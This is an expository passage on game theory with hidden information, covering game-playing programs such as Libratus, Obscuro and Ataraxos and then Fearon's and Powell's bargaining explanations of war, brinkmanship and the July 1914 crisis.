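A program for a game with hidden information therefore needs some plan for the whole game before it can work on a part. For a large game, programmers usually first solve a simplified version, which might allow only a few bet sizes, and use the solution as a rough plan, or *blueprint*. During play, the program recalculates the part of the game it has reached in more detail, which is called *subgame solving*.

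The obvious approach is to assume that both players have followed the blueprint so far, but player 1 can exploit this assumption. Suppose the blueprint for the coin game has player 1 keep 3/4 of the heads coins and 1/2 of the tails coins. Out of four heads and four tails, player 1 keeps three heads and two tails, so player 2 puts the chance of heads at 60% and always guesses heads. Player 1 can then abandon the blueprint, sell every heads coin and keep every tails coin, for an average of 0.75.

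Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe because it can increase a strategy's *exploitability*, the amount above the value of the game that an opponent who knew the strategy perfectly could win against it. The value of the coin game is 0, so the last column of the table gives the exploitability of each guessing rate.

Safe methods give the opponent, player 1, an extra option before the recalculated part begins. After looking at the coin, player 1 can either continue or take the amount that best play against the blueprint would have earned from that point. In Brown and Sandholm's example, this amount is 0 for heads and 0.50 for tails. If player 2 planned always to guess heads, player 1 would continue with tails and get 1 instead of 0.50, so the calculation avoids that plan. The resulting strategy is never more exploitable than the blueprint.

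A safe method can still produce a poor strategy. One such method has player 2 guess heads 5/8 of the time, which leaves player 1 an average of 3/8. Brown and Sandholm's improvement also counts what the opponent gave up to reach this point in the game. If player 1 keeps a heads coin, they have passed up 0.50, so player 2 can concede up to that much after heads and concentrate on guarding against tails. This lets player 2 guess heads the optimal 25% of the time.

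### Learning from regret

The rough plan still has to come from somewhere. In principle, von Neumann's table of complete strategies would do, but even a modest card game has far too many strategies to list. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which adjusts each decision separately. The program plays both sides and repeats these steps:

1. Start with any strategy for each player, such as equal probabilities for every action.
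2. At each information set, calculate what each action would earn on average against the opponent's current strategy. Weight the result by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead play there if the player were trying to reach it. This is the action's *counterfactual value*.
3. Subtract the value of the player's current mixture from the value of each action. The difference is the *regret* for not having chosen that action every time. Add it to a running total.
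4. In the next round, choose each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, and drop actions whose total is zero or negative. If no total is positive, go back to equal probabilities.
5. After many rounds, use the average of all the strategies played.

The weights in step 2 leave out the player's own probabilities so that a player who has stopped going to some part of the game can still learn whether it has become worth visiting.

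In the High/Low game, for example, player 1 always bets with High, so the only unknowns are how often player 1 bluffs with Low and how often player 2 calls. The method starts both frequencies at one half.

| Round | Bluffs | Calls | Total regret: bluff | Total regret: check | Total regret: call | Total regret: fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
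| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | −1.125 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −1 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.5 |

In round 1, for example, a bluff wins 1 in half of cases and loses 2 in the other half, for an average of −0.5. A check loses 1. Player 1 holds Low half the time, so the counterfactual values are −0.25 for bluffing and −0.5 for checking, and the current mixture is worth −0.375. The regret for bluffing is therefore 0.125, and player 1 bluffs every time in round 2.

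The strategies never stop changing. Player 2 keeps calling until the regret for not folding has built up, then folds most of the time in round 7, and player 1 starts bluffing again in round 10. But averaged over the first ten rounds, player 1 bluffs 24% of the time and player 2 calls 57% of the time, and with more rounds these averages approach the correct 1/3 and 2/3. In any two-player zero-sum game, if the regrets at every information set are small, neither player could have done much better over all the rounds with a single fixed strategy. Neither could therefore gain much by departing from the average strategies, so these are close to an equilibrium.

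### The poker programs

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, has about 10^13 decision points. Brown and Sandholm report that researchers have essentially solved it as a whole. No-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, has 10^161 decision points, so programs have to compute part of their strategy during the game. DeepStack and Libratus reached professional level at the two-player version in 2017 by solving subgames as they played. Brown and Sandholm built Libratus and describe it as the first program to beat top humans at that game. In 2019, their program Pluribus won at the six-player version. The minimax guarantee does not apply to six players, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength is its results rather than a theorem.

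Poker suits these methods because it has fairly little hidden information. Once a player has seen their own two cards, the opponent can hold only 1,225 possible hands, and every bet is public. A computer can easily keep all the possibilities in memory.

### Chess in the fog

Fog of War chess is the closest comparison with ordinary chess, because the pieces and the way they move are the same. It has four main differences:

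- Each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to.
- If something blocks a pawn, its owner knows that the square is occupied but not by what, unless another piece could capture there.
- Nobody announces check. A player wins by capturing the king, so a player can lose by leaving the king open to an attacker they cannot see.
- A player who leaves the opponent without a legal move wins, whereas in ordinary chess this is a draw.

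Both players always know which moves they can legally make. They also know the starting position, and there is no shuffled deck, so only moves are hidden.

A player's information set, the set of positions the player cannot tell apart, can grow from hundreds of positions to millions and shrink back to hundreds within a few moves. Zhang and Sandholm illustrate how large it can get with an imagined position in which the pawns are locked together across the middle of the board and each side has rearranged its other pieces on its first three rows. A side's two bishops can stand in 12 × 12 ways and its other six pieces in 22 × 21 × 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 / 4 ways, which makes about 2 × 10^9 arrangements. In practice, players work hard to see more, and the average information set in the researchers' test games had 17,264 positions.

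A player who can't see all the pieces has to consider more than the positions that might be the real one. Suppose White cannot tell position 1 from position 2. To predict what Black would do in position 2, White has to consider what Black would see there, and Black might be unable to tell position 2 from position 3. Position 3 then matters to White's decision, even if White knows that it isn't the real one. All the positions that such a chain can reach form the *common-knowledge set*. Zhang and Sandholm give two positions, each reached after only two moves by each side, that look unrelated but are joined by a chain of nine links.

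| | Two-player Texas hold'em | Fog of War chess |
|---|---|---|
| Largest information set | 1,225 | at least 2 × 10^9 |
| Largest common-knowledge set | about 1.6 × 10^6 | at least 4 × 10^18 |

The subgame methods behind the poker programs start from the common-knowledge set. For Fog of War chess, no computer could list it.

### How Obscuro chooses a move

Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, cuts the chain short. On each turn it goes through these steps:

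1. It lists every position that fits what it has seen so far and picks a few hundred of them at random.
2. It adds these to the part of the tree it saved from its previous turn. If it is playing White, it discards a saved position once White knows that Black knows that White knows that the position is not the real one.
3. It calculates an approximate equilibrium of this smaller game with a fast version of CFR.
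4. It extends the tree where the calculated strategies are likely to lead, and uses Stockfish, a leading program for ordinary chess, to evaluate the new positions.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until its time is up, then picks a move from the probabilities it has calculated.

Step 2 is a compromise, because a discarded position can occasionally matter. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that the method has no guarantee of safety and can in principle make a strategy worse. Step 4 is also a compromise, because Stockfish evaluates each position as if both players could see the whole board. But the search doesn't depend on Stockfish's evaluations. A version of Obscuro that only counted pieces and visible squares still scored 55% against the best earlier program.

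| Opponent | Games | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sandholm's program of 2021 | 1,000 | 85.1% |
| Human players rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97% |
| The top-ranked human player | 20 | 80% (16 wins, 4 losses) |
| Obscuro with fewer limits on randomizing | 1,000 | 70.2% |

Twenty games is a small sample, but two equal players would produce a result at least this lopsided only about 1.2% of the time. Each player had three minutes plus two seconds a move, which is how people usually play this variant. Obscuro ran on an ordinary desktop computer.

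### How freely should a program randomize?

The last row of the table seems to be evidence against random play. Obscuro never chooses among more than its three most likely moves. It randomizes only when its calculations suggest that doing so won't bring its expected value below what it was before the turn. Otherwise, it plays the most likely move. Zhang and Sandholm tested these limits by playing Obscuro against a copy without them. The version with the limits won 662 games, drew 79 and lost 259.

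The likely reason is that many of the small probabilities were errors. CFR strategies swing back and forth from round to round, as they did in the High/Low game, and only their average has a proven guarantee. Obscuro uses the strategy from the last round, so a bad move may have some probability because of when the calculation stopped. Limiting the choice to a few moves removes much of this noise.

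The test does not show that a program can safely be predictable, because both copies randomized and neither studied the other's habits. In the High/Low game, bluffing too often hurts player 1 only once player 2 notices, so a match between two programs that don't track each other's habits cannot measure the harm. The match against the top-ranked human, who had a night to look over the first ten games, was a better test. Even so, ten games reveal little about a strategy that covers millions of positions.

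Zhang and Sandholm argue that Fog of War chess requires random play, because an opponent who could predict a player's moves exactly would in effect see the whole board. In their first example, White opens by advancing the pawn in front of the queen's bishop two squares, and Black replies by advancing the pawn in front of the queen two squares. White can now bring out a knight to put pressure on the black pawn, or send the queen to the edge of the board, where it attacks the black king from a square that Black cannot see. No reply protects both the king and the pawn. White gains almost a pawn on average by usually moving the knight and occasionally the queen.

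A player who randomizes like this sometimes loses within a few moves. Obscuro, playing Black, occasionally leaves its king open to that queen move, and an opponent who happened to try it would win on the third move. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all such losses are part of optimal play, because covering every threat every time would be worse overall.

The program also bluffs. In one game, White's bishop captured a piece and was left unprotected. Black could have taken the bishop but could not see where White's queen was, so as far as Black knew, taking it risked losing a queen.

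In the fog, players need to choose some moves at random even when only the two kings remain. This position is a draw in ordinary chess because a lone king cannot give checkmate, but in the fog a king can unknowingly move next to the other and be captured. A black king with two adjacent safe squares can pick one at random and then move back and forth between them. If the white king comes close, it loses half the time, so Black is guaranteed at least a draw on average. A king stuck on the edge of the board may have no such pair of squares, and White can then have the better chances.

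### Stratego

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on their side of the board, in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. The players then take turns moving, and each tries to capture the other's Flag. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both ranks become visible and the weaker one comes off the board. Almost everything a player does reveals information about their pieces. For example, a piece that moves cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, because those never move.

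In 2022 Google DeepMind's program DeepNash played Stratego at expert level without searching during the game. Google DeepMind (2022) argued that searching the game tree does not scale to a game with this much hidden information, and reported that DeepNash ranked in the all-time top three on the online platform Gravon. Ataraxos, a later and much stronger program, does search during play. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, which first circulated as *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*.

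Ataraxos learned by playing against itself, starting from random play and using no human games. One neural network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them. After each batch of games, training made the choices that had led to wins more likely. With hidden information, this can make strategies cycle, as they did in the High/Low game. Sokota and colleagues reduced the cycling by limiting how much each update could change the strategy and by penalizing strategies that became too predictable. They relaxed the penalty and made the updates smaller as training went on.

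A third network, the *belief network*, learned to predict the hidden pieces. The researchers could train it on millions of positions from self-play, where the hidden pieces are known afterwards. The trained network can generate complete arrangements of the opponent's pieces, producing likelier arrangements more often.

When Ataraxos has to move, it draws a sample of these arrangements. It tries each promising move against them, plays on for 40 moves with its own network playing both sides, and estimates who is winning at the end. It averages these estimates for each move and somewhat raises the probabilities its network gave to the better moves. Then it picks a move at random using the new probabilities. Sokota and colleagues describe this process as one more step of training, applied to a single decision. The process took a little over a second per move.

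They also measured how much each part of the search contributes, in Elo points.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Full search, but with beliefs that assume the opponent moves at random | 2148 |
| Full search, but with no penalty for departing from the trained strategy | 1733 |

The belief network helps, but the penalty matters far more. Without the penalty, the search finds moves that work only against opponents that play like Ataraxos's own network, and the program plays much worse than it would with no search.

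### The match with Niemeijer and what it cost

In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, a four-time world champion with more titles than anyone else in the game. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so any weakness he found would still be there the next day, and he earned extra money for each win and draw. These conditions make the match a better test of exploitability than most contests between people and programs, although one player can look for only so many weaknesses in 20 games. Ataraxos also used a new arrangement of its pieces in every game, so studying earlier games was of limited use. Shortly afterwards, visitors to the world championship played 40 games against it and won 2.

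Players said the ranks of Ataraxos's pieces were unusually hard to guess from how they moved. According to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), Gabriele Farina, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a person may get scared when their most valuable piece is exposed, while Ataraxos does not overreact or give its secrets away. Player 1 needed the same skill in Aumann and Maschler's repeated games, where acting on a secret revealed it.

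The final training of Ataraxos took 16 Nvidia H100 processors for a week, plus four more for four days to train the belief network. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at under $8,000, and estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. The Ataraxos figure excludes salaries and the earlier experiments that led to the final design. Ataraxos needed about 160 million games of self-play, compared with about 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

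The two programs have not played each other, because DeepMind told the researchers that DeepNash's code no longer works. Sokota and colleagues consider DeepNash's online ranking weak evidence of top-level play, since few strong players still used Gravon by then. They made a rival program, but results from the 2023 world championship support their judgement. DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 there, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

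### Can a program trust its beliefs?

Ataraxos's belief network assumes that the opponent has been playing like Ataraxos. The coin game showed the danger of such an assumption. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example in which even a correct belief is not enough.

Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium both choose heads 2/3 of the time. If player 1 correctly believes that player 2 does this, heads earns an average of 2/3 × 1 and tails earns 1/3 × 2, which is the same. As in the High/Low game, the correct belief gives player 1 no reason to keep to the equilibrium frequencies, so a search based on it may settle on tails every time. An opponent who noticed would switch to heads, and player 1 would win nothing.

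Kubicek and colleagues test two remedies. In one, the program trains further during the game, with the opponent given the extra option from the safe methods above. Earlier programs had to build the whole subgame in memory to do this, whereas theirs only draws samples from it. In the other, the program stays close to its trained strategy, as Ataraxos does, but trains for many steps instead of one. They prove that if this is applied to a whole game, the new exploitability is at most

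ε + R√(4ε/η)

Here ε is the exploitability of the trained strategies, R is the largest payoff and η is the strength of the pull back towards those strategies. With R and η both 1, an ε of 0.0001 gives a limit of about 0.02, while an ε of 0.01 gives 0.21. A nearly perfect strategy is therefore quite safe to adjust, but the limit guarantees little for a mediocre one. The limit also does not fully apply to a program that recalculates only the part of the game it has reached.

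In Battleship, a program with this extra training won over 80% of its games against a copy without it. Like Obscuro's match against itself, this result measures strength against only one opponent. The researchers measured exploitability directly only in small games, where the extra training helped weak strategies a lot and slightly harmed strong ones.

### Generals.io

The online game Generals.io adds simultaneous moves and time pressure, with both sides moving every half second. Two players spread armies over a grid, and each sees only their own squares and the ones next to them. The first to capture the other's base, the "general", wins. A public scoreboard shows how much land and how many units each side has, so a careful player can infer some of what the other is doing out of sight.

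*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that uses no search and no separate belief network. It trained for seven days on four graphics processors by playing against its current self, and the only feedback was whether it had won. Over two months it came first in all ten weekly rankings of the public two-player ladder. It beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. The second result is less certain, because a program equal to its opponent would do at least that well about 3% of the time. Players have only half a second per move, so some of the program's advantage may be speed rather than better reasoning about what is hidden.

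The program seems to have developed something like beliefs about where the enemy general is. Straka and colleagues looked at which parts of the board the network gave most weight to. Once the two armies had met, but before the enemy general was visible, one component of the network pointed to the block of nine squares containing the general 32% of the time, and to that block or a neighbouring one 79% of the time. Random guessing would be right 1.6% and 12% of the time. This shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the program uses it to choose moves.

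MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes a study that challenged the field's long-held faith in algorithms built on game theory. According to Straka and colleagues' summary, ordinary trial-and-error learning, when carefully tuned, matched or beat specialized methods such as counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) on standard test games.

### What these programs need

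Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. The simulator must be fast because learning takes many games. Ataraxos played more games in a week than all human players could in many lifetimes, and the Generals.io simulator can advance more than 40 million game turns per second on a single processor. The simulator must also be accurate because a program learns to win the simulated game, which may differ from the real one. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games in their simulator and every square matched on every turn, but nobody could check a simulated war that way.

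The rules also have to stay fixed. Obscuro could not list every position that fits its observations if new kinds of pieces could appear.

The opponents' goals are also known in advance. In a zero-sum game, a copy of the program with the payoffs reversed has the same goal as any real opponent, so self-play prepares the program for all of them. Known payoffs are enough even when they aren't opposed. The methods behind Ataraxos also set records in Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Results are less decisive in games where players have to communicate or make deals. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* notes that when a program beat bridge champions in 2022, they played a version without the bidding. It adds that Meta's Cicero reached the top 10% of an online league in Diplomacy, a game of alliances and betrayals, without clearly surpassing the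 best humans.

Suppose a programmer trains a program through self-play to play the hold-or-strike game between two neighbours. If both copies were peaceful, they might learn to hold back and would never meet a hostile neighbour. The programmer could follow Harsanyi and have the simulator make some neighbours hostile, but would have to choose what percentage, and the program's best choice depends on that percentage. Millions of games would make the program very good at the simulated game, but would provide no evidence about how likely its real neighbour is to be hostile.

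## How hidden strength and resolve can lead to war

In the hold-or-strike game, the two neighbours can only attack or hold back. Governments can also make each other offers, which makes war harder to explain. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would be better off agreeing to its result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational leaders from reaching such an agreement.

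### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two states have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each on average, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

More generally, suppose that A wins a war with probability p, that the winner takes a stake worth 1, and that war costs A c_A and B c_B. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If A gets a share x and B gets the rest, both prefer this settlement to war when

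p − c_A < x < p + c_B

These settlements form the *bargaining range*. Its width is c_A + c_B, so the range always exists if war is costly. Costs are measured relative to the value of the stake, so a state that cares little about the issue has a high cost even if war would do it little damage. A state with a low cost has strong *resolve*, meaning that it will accept heavy losses or risk rather than give way.

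The argument assumes that the stake can be divided, that each side has some true probability of winning a war even if leaders disagree about it, and that leaders do not prefer a gamble to getting its average result for certain. Fearon doubts that many leaders have preferred such gambles, though Hitler may be an exception.

The bargaining range undermines some popular explanations of war. People often say that states fight because no world government stops them, or because each side expects to gain more than it loses. Neither explains why both sides would pass up a settlement that is better still. Fearon found three explanations that do:

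- Leaders have private information about their strength or resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it.
- The sides cannot commit themselves to keeping an agreement.
- The stake cannot be divided.

### One demand, two possible opponents

Suppose A and B dispute a stake worth 100. Both know that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that war would cost A 10. Only B knows whether war would cost B 5 or 35. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

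War is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A. It is worth 40 − 5 = 35 to a low-cost B, who therefore accepts any demand up to 65. It is worth 40 − 35 = 5 to a high-cost B, who accepts any demand up to 95. A's choice is between these two figures, because any other demand would either win less from the same types or start a war with both. If h is the probability that B has the high cost, A's average results are

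- demand 65: 65 for certain
- demand 95: 95h + 50(1 − h) = 50 + 45h

A does better with the larger demand when 50 + 45h > 65, or h > 1/3. At even odds (h = 1/2), A would earn an average of 72.5 by demanding 95, so it makes that demand, and war follows half the time.

If A knew B's cost, it would demand 65 from a low-cost B and 95 from a high-cost B, and there would be no war. If the two types were equally likely, A would average 80. When B's cost is hidden, A averages 7.5 less, but it still does better by risking war than by settling for 65. B gains nothing from the secrecy, because a low-cost B ends up with 35 and a high-cost B with 5 whether or not A knows B's cost.

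A is also more willing to risk war when its own cost is lower. If war cost A 25 instead of 10, A would demand 95 only if the probability that B was the high-cost type exceeded 1/2. If war cost A nothing, that threshold would fall to 1/7. Fearon proved a general version in which B's cost can take a continuous range of values. If A's own cost is low enough, A's best demand in that version always carries some risk of war.

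The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In this example, both sides agree that A would win 60% of the time, but war can still follow because A does not know B's resolve.

Hidden strength can also cause war. If both states in the $100 example were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split of the $100 could satisfy both. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew its own largely untested army better than Russia did. Japan had offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians refused them because they believed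 they were in the stronger position.

### Why B cannot cure this by saying it is tough

A low-cost B would like to warn A that it will fight over a demand of 95. If A believed the warning, it would demand 65. But then a high-cost B would give the same warning, to keep 35 instead of 5. Because both types would give the warning, A learns nothing from it and still demands 95.

Fearon showed that B cannot solve this problem by choosing different words. Suppose two messages led A to make different demands. Any B that would accept the larger demand would do better to send the message that led to the smaller one. Only a B that meant to fight would still send the other message, so the larger demand would always lead to war, and A would do better to demand 60, which every type accepts. Fearon's proof covers the equilibria in which A does not choose randomly among demands. He thought the result also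 held for the other equilibria but could not prove it.

Cheap talk reduced the risk in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race because some types wanted to match what the other side did. Here, every type of B wants A to ask for less.

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, qualifies this result. In his model, a threatened state can not only fight or back down but also find new allies, build arms or strike first. A hostile statement may provoke these additional responses, so a state that does not mean it has a reason to keep quiet. Trager finds that diplomatic statements can therefore change what the other side believes, even though making one does not in itself leave the speaker worse off.

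In 1904, Japan could not simply tell Russia how good its forces were, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Other states have exaggerated their strength. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* repeats a story that the Soviet Union flew the same planes over a military parade more than once to make its fleet look larger.

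A state can try to back its words with a costly signal, such as mobilizing troops, signing an alliance or making a public commitment that its leaders would be embarrassed to break. As with Spence's workers, the signal has to be less attractive to the type that wants to imitate it. Simply spending money doesn't work in the demand example, because a high-cost B would gain 30 by persuading A that it is tough, while a low-cost B would gain nothing, since it gets 35 either way.

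A risk of war works better as a signal because a high-cost B loses more from war. Suppose A makes slightly softer demands, 60 from a B it believes has low costs and 90 from any other. B can take a step, such as mobilizing, that convinces A that its costs are low but starts a war with probability r. A high-cost B that copies the step gets 40 if peace holds and 5 if war breaks out, an average of 40 − 35r. It gets 10 if it does not copy, so it is deterred only if r is at least 6/7. A low-cost B averages 40 − 5r, which is never less than the 35 it would get by fighting. If the two types are equally likely and r is 6/7, war breaks out about 43% of the time, compared with 50% without the signal. Fearon warns that such signals generally do not remove the risk of war and may even raise it.

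### The threat that leaves something to chance

A state has trouble making even a sincere nuclear threat believable, because carrying it out would destroy the state too. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposed a solution he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government takes a step that could lead to a war neither side wants, such as putting its forces on alert or sending ships into a blockade, rather than threatening to start a nuclear war deliberately. A radar operator might then misread a screen, or a local commander might open fire. Schelling compared the brink to a slope on which a person might slip, rather than the edge of a cliff from which they would have to jump. *Brinkmanship* is a contest in which the two sides raise this shared risk until one of them gives way.

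Suppose that winning a dispute is worth V more to a government than giving way, and that nuclear war is worth D less. Holding out for one more step brings a risk r of war. If there is no war, the opponent gives way with probability q, and otherwise the government gives way itself. Holding out is better than giving way immediately if

(1 − r)qV > rD

which means r < qV/(qV + D). If V is 20, D is 1,000 and q is 1/2, the government should hold out only if the risk is below about 1%. A government that values winning at 50 should accept up to about 2.4%. A step with a 2% risk would therefore make the first government give way but not the second. Neither would start a war on purpose, since that would mean losing 1,000 over a dispute worth 20 or 50.

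Small risks add up. If each step has a 1% chance of war, ten steps have a combined chance of almost 10%.

If both governments knew all these numbers, the one with the lower limit could expect to lose and might as well give way at the start. Uncertainty about resolve gives both a reason to continue. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Powell (1988) modelled crises in which neither side knows how resolute the other is. In his model, the more resolute side may lose, greater resolve can make a state less likely to win, and reducing the sides' misperceptions can make a crisis less stable.

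The small example above suggests how the second finding, which seems odd, could arise. If a government randomizes between holding out and giving way at a risk of 1%, the opponent must give way just often enough to leave the government indifferent between the two, as player 2's calling rate does for player 1 in the High/Low game. The opponent gives way about 51% of the time if winning is worth 20 to the government, but only about 20% of the time if it is worth 50, so the government with more to gain faces a more stubborn opponent.

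Chance plays a different part in brinkmanship than in bluffing. A poker player randomizes so that the opponent cannot tell which bets are bluffs, and a bluff fails if the opponent finds out. A brinkmanship threat works even if both sides know the exact odds of disaster, and openness about those odds may make it stronger. A bluffer also chooses every action they take, whereas in brinkmanship neither side chooses the final slide into war, and both lose by it. Governments can combine the two, for example by taking a risky step while only pretending to be ready for the next one.

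Strategists still use the idea. Seibt (2026) suggests that it might deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan at a time when many people doubt that the United States is able or willing to defend the island. He calls the strategy precarious because it depends on what Chinese leaders calculate and assume.

### Wars without secrets

Fearon's second explanation applies even if neither side hides anything. Suppose two states, A and B, divide a value of 100 every year, and A is growing stronger. A would win a war with probability 0.4 today and 0.7 from next year on. A war would settle the division for good but destroy 20% of the value.

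- If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 a year.
- If B waits, A will be able to demand 0.7 × 80 = 56 a year, which leaves B with 44.

If B cares enough about the future, it attacks now. Both would prefer a lasting deal that gave A 40 a year and B 60, since war now is worth only 32 a year to A. But nothing would make A keep the deal once it had grown stronger. B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears an attack by A.

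Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the condition for this kind of war. If A's chance of winning will rise by Δ and war destroys a fraction d, a sufficiently patient B attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

When d is 0.2, B attacks only if A's chance of winning will rise by more than 25 percentage points. If it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6, B would not attack, because it could keep 52 a year by waiting.

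A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect. Suppose that, in the demand example with a low-cost B, A would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first but only 0.5 if B did. A would then need at least 70 − 10 = 60 to hold back, and B would need at least 50 − 5 = 45. Together they would need 105, but there is only 100 to share. However they divide it, at least one side would do better to attack, even if it were sure that the other would not. Peaceful neighbours in the hold-or-strike game, by contrast, strike only if they fear an attack.

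A third form arises when the disputed territory or good is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted small islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused to give them up, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that Fearon thinks both clearly wanted to avoid.

Powell argues that these are three versions of one problem, a large and rapid shift in power. If striking first is an advantage, a state that holds back lets the other side become stronger, just as B does by waiting while A grows.

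Powell also treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem. Suppose the 100 in the demand example were a holy site that only one side could own. A war would give A a 60% chance of owning it, but the two sides could draw lots with the same odds and avoid the losses from fighting. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But the loser of the draw may refuse to hand over the site. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway.

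Private information and commitment problems can also combine. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who pointed out that large, rapid shifts in power usually come from deliberate arming, such as a nuclear weapons programme. If everyone could see the programme, the threat of an attack would deter a state from starting it. When a state can arm in secret, a rival may attack on suspicion alone, sometimes when the state is not arming. Debs and Monteiro used this to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons. David Lake concluded in 2010 that bargaining theory only partly explains the war, because leaders on both sides deceived themselves as well as each other.

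### July 1914

The weeks before the First World War are a good test because historians have studied the documents closely. After the heir to its throne was murdered, Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia. Germany secretly backed Austria-Hungary, while Russia supported Serbia. Much depended on whether Russia, France and Britain would fight.

Fearon asks why German leaders did not simply ask the Russians and the British what they would do. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military action against Serbia. Such warnings had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Germans expected Russia to issue warnings whether or not it would fight, so they could not use them to judge its intentions.

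German leaders also hid their intentions. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking directly what Britain would do and pretended to go along with a British proposal for mediation. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

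Other historians dispute that misjudgement was the cause. Fritz Fischer and his followers argue that German leaders wanted the war, in which case an earlier British warning might have changed little. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, and German leaders did fear the growth of Russian power. Stephen Van Evera emphasizes their belief that striking first would give them an advantage.

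Fearon replies that German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would give way, so fear of Russia's growth probably did not cause the war by itself. That fear made them more willing to risk war. In the demand example, a state that expects to fare worse later acts as if war now were less harmful, and A's threshold for the dangerous demand falls from 1/3 towards 1/7. A belief that striking first brings an advantage also narrows the bargaining range, although Fearon notes that this became a concern only late in the crisis.

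The documents are strong evidence that leaders discounted warnings because they expected bluster. They are weaker evidence that honest warnings would have prevented war, because that depends on whether Germany would have accepted a settlement that Russia could also accept.

Even a perfect record might not explain why this crisis led to war when earlier ones did not. According to *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999), Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. In the demand example at even odds, A makes the same demand for the same reasons whether B has a low or high cost. An observer who knew everything A knew could only put the chance of war at one half. The theory is therefore easier to test on many crises than on one.

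### Long wars and opponents who cannot be satisfied

If wars begin because the sides do not know each other's strength and resolve, they should end once fighting has revealed both. Many do end fairly quickly. Powell reports that the 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average. But of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fearon observed in a later study of civil wars that after a few years, both sides usually know each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve.

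A commitment problem can explain why two sides keep fighting. A government that is temporarily weak can offer rebels a share of power, but the rebels expect it to take that share back when it recovers. This does not explain how fighting solves the problem unless one side destroys the other. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) try to explain this with a model in which states fight a series of battles. The destruction gradually reduces what either side could gain by continuing the war, until both can make peace without inviting a surprise attack.

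Powell also objects to what the standard models imply when nothing is hidden. A state in these models always prefers to satisfy its opponent, however much that takes. In the demand example, a high-cost B whose cost was known would give up 95 out of 100 to avoid a war. Powell thinks this can't explain why Britain went to war in 1939. British leaders were very unsure of Hitler's aims through most of the 1930s, and they made larger and larger concessions, hoping to satisfy him. They went to war after they became surer of what he wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demands in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

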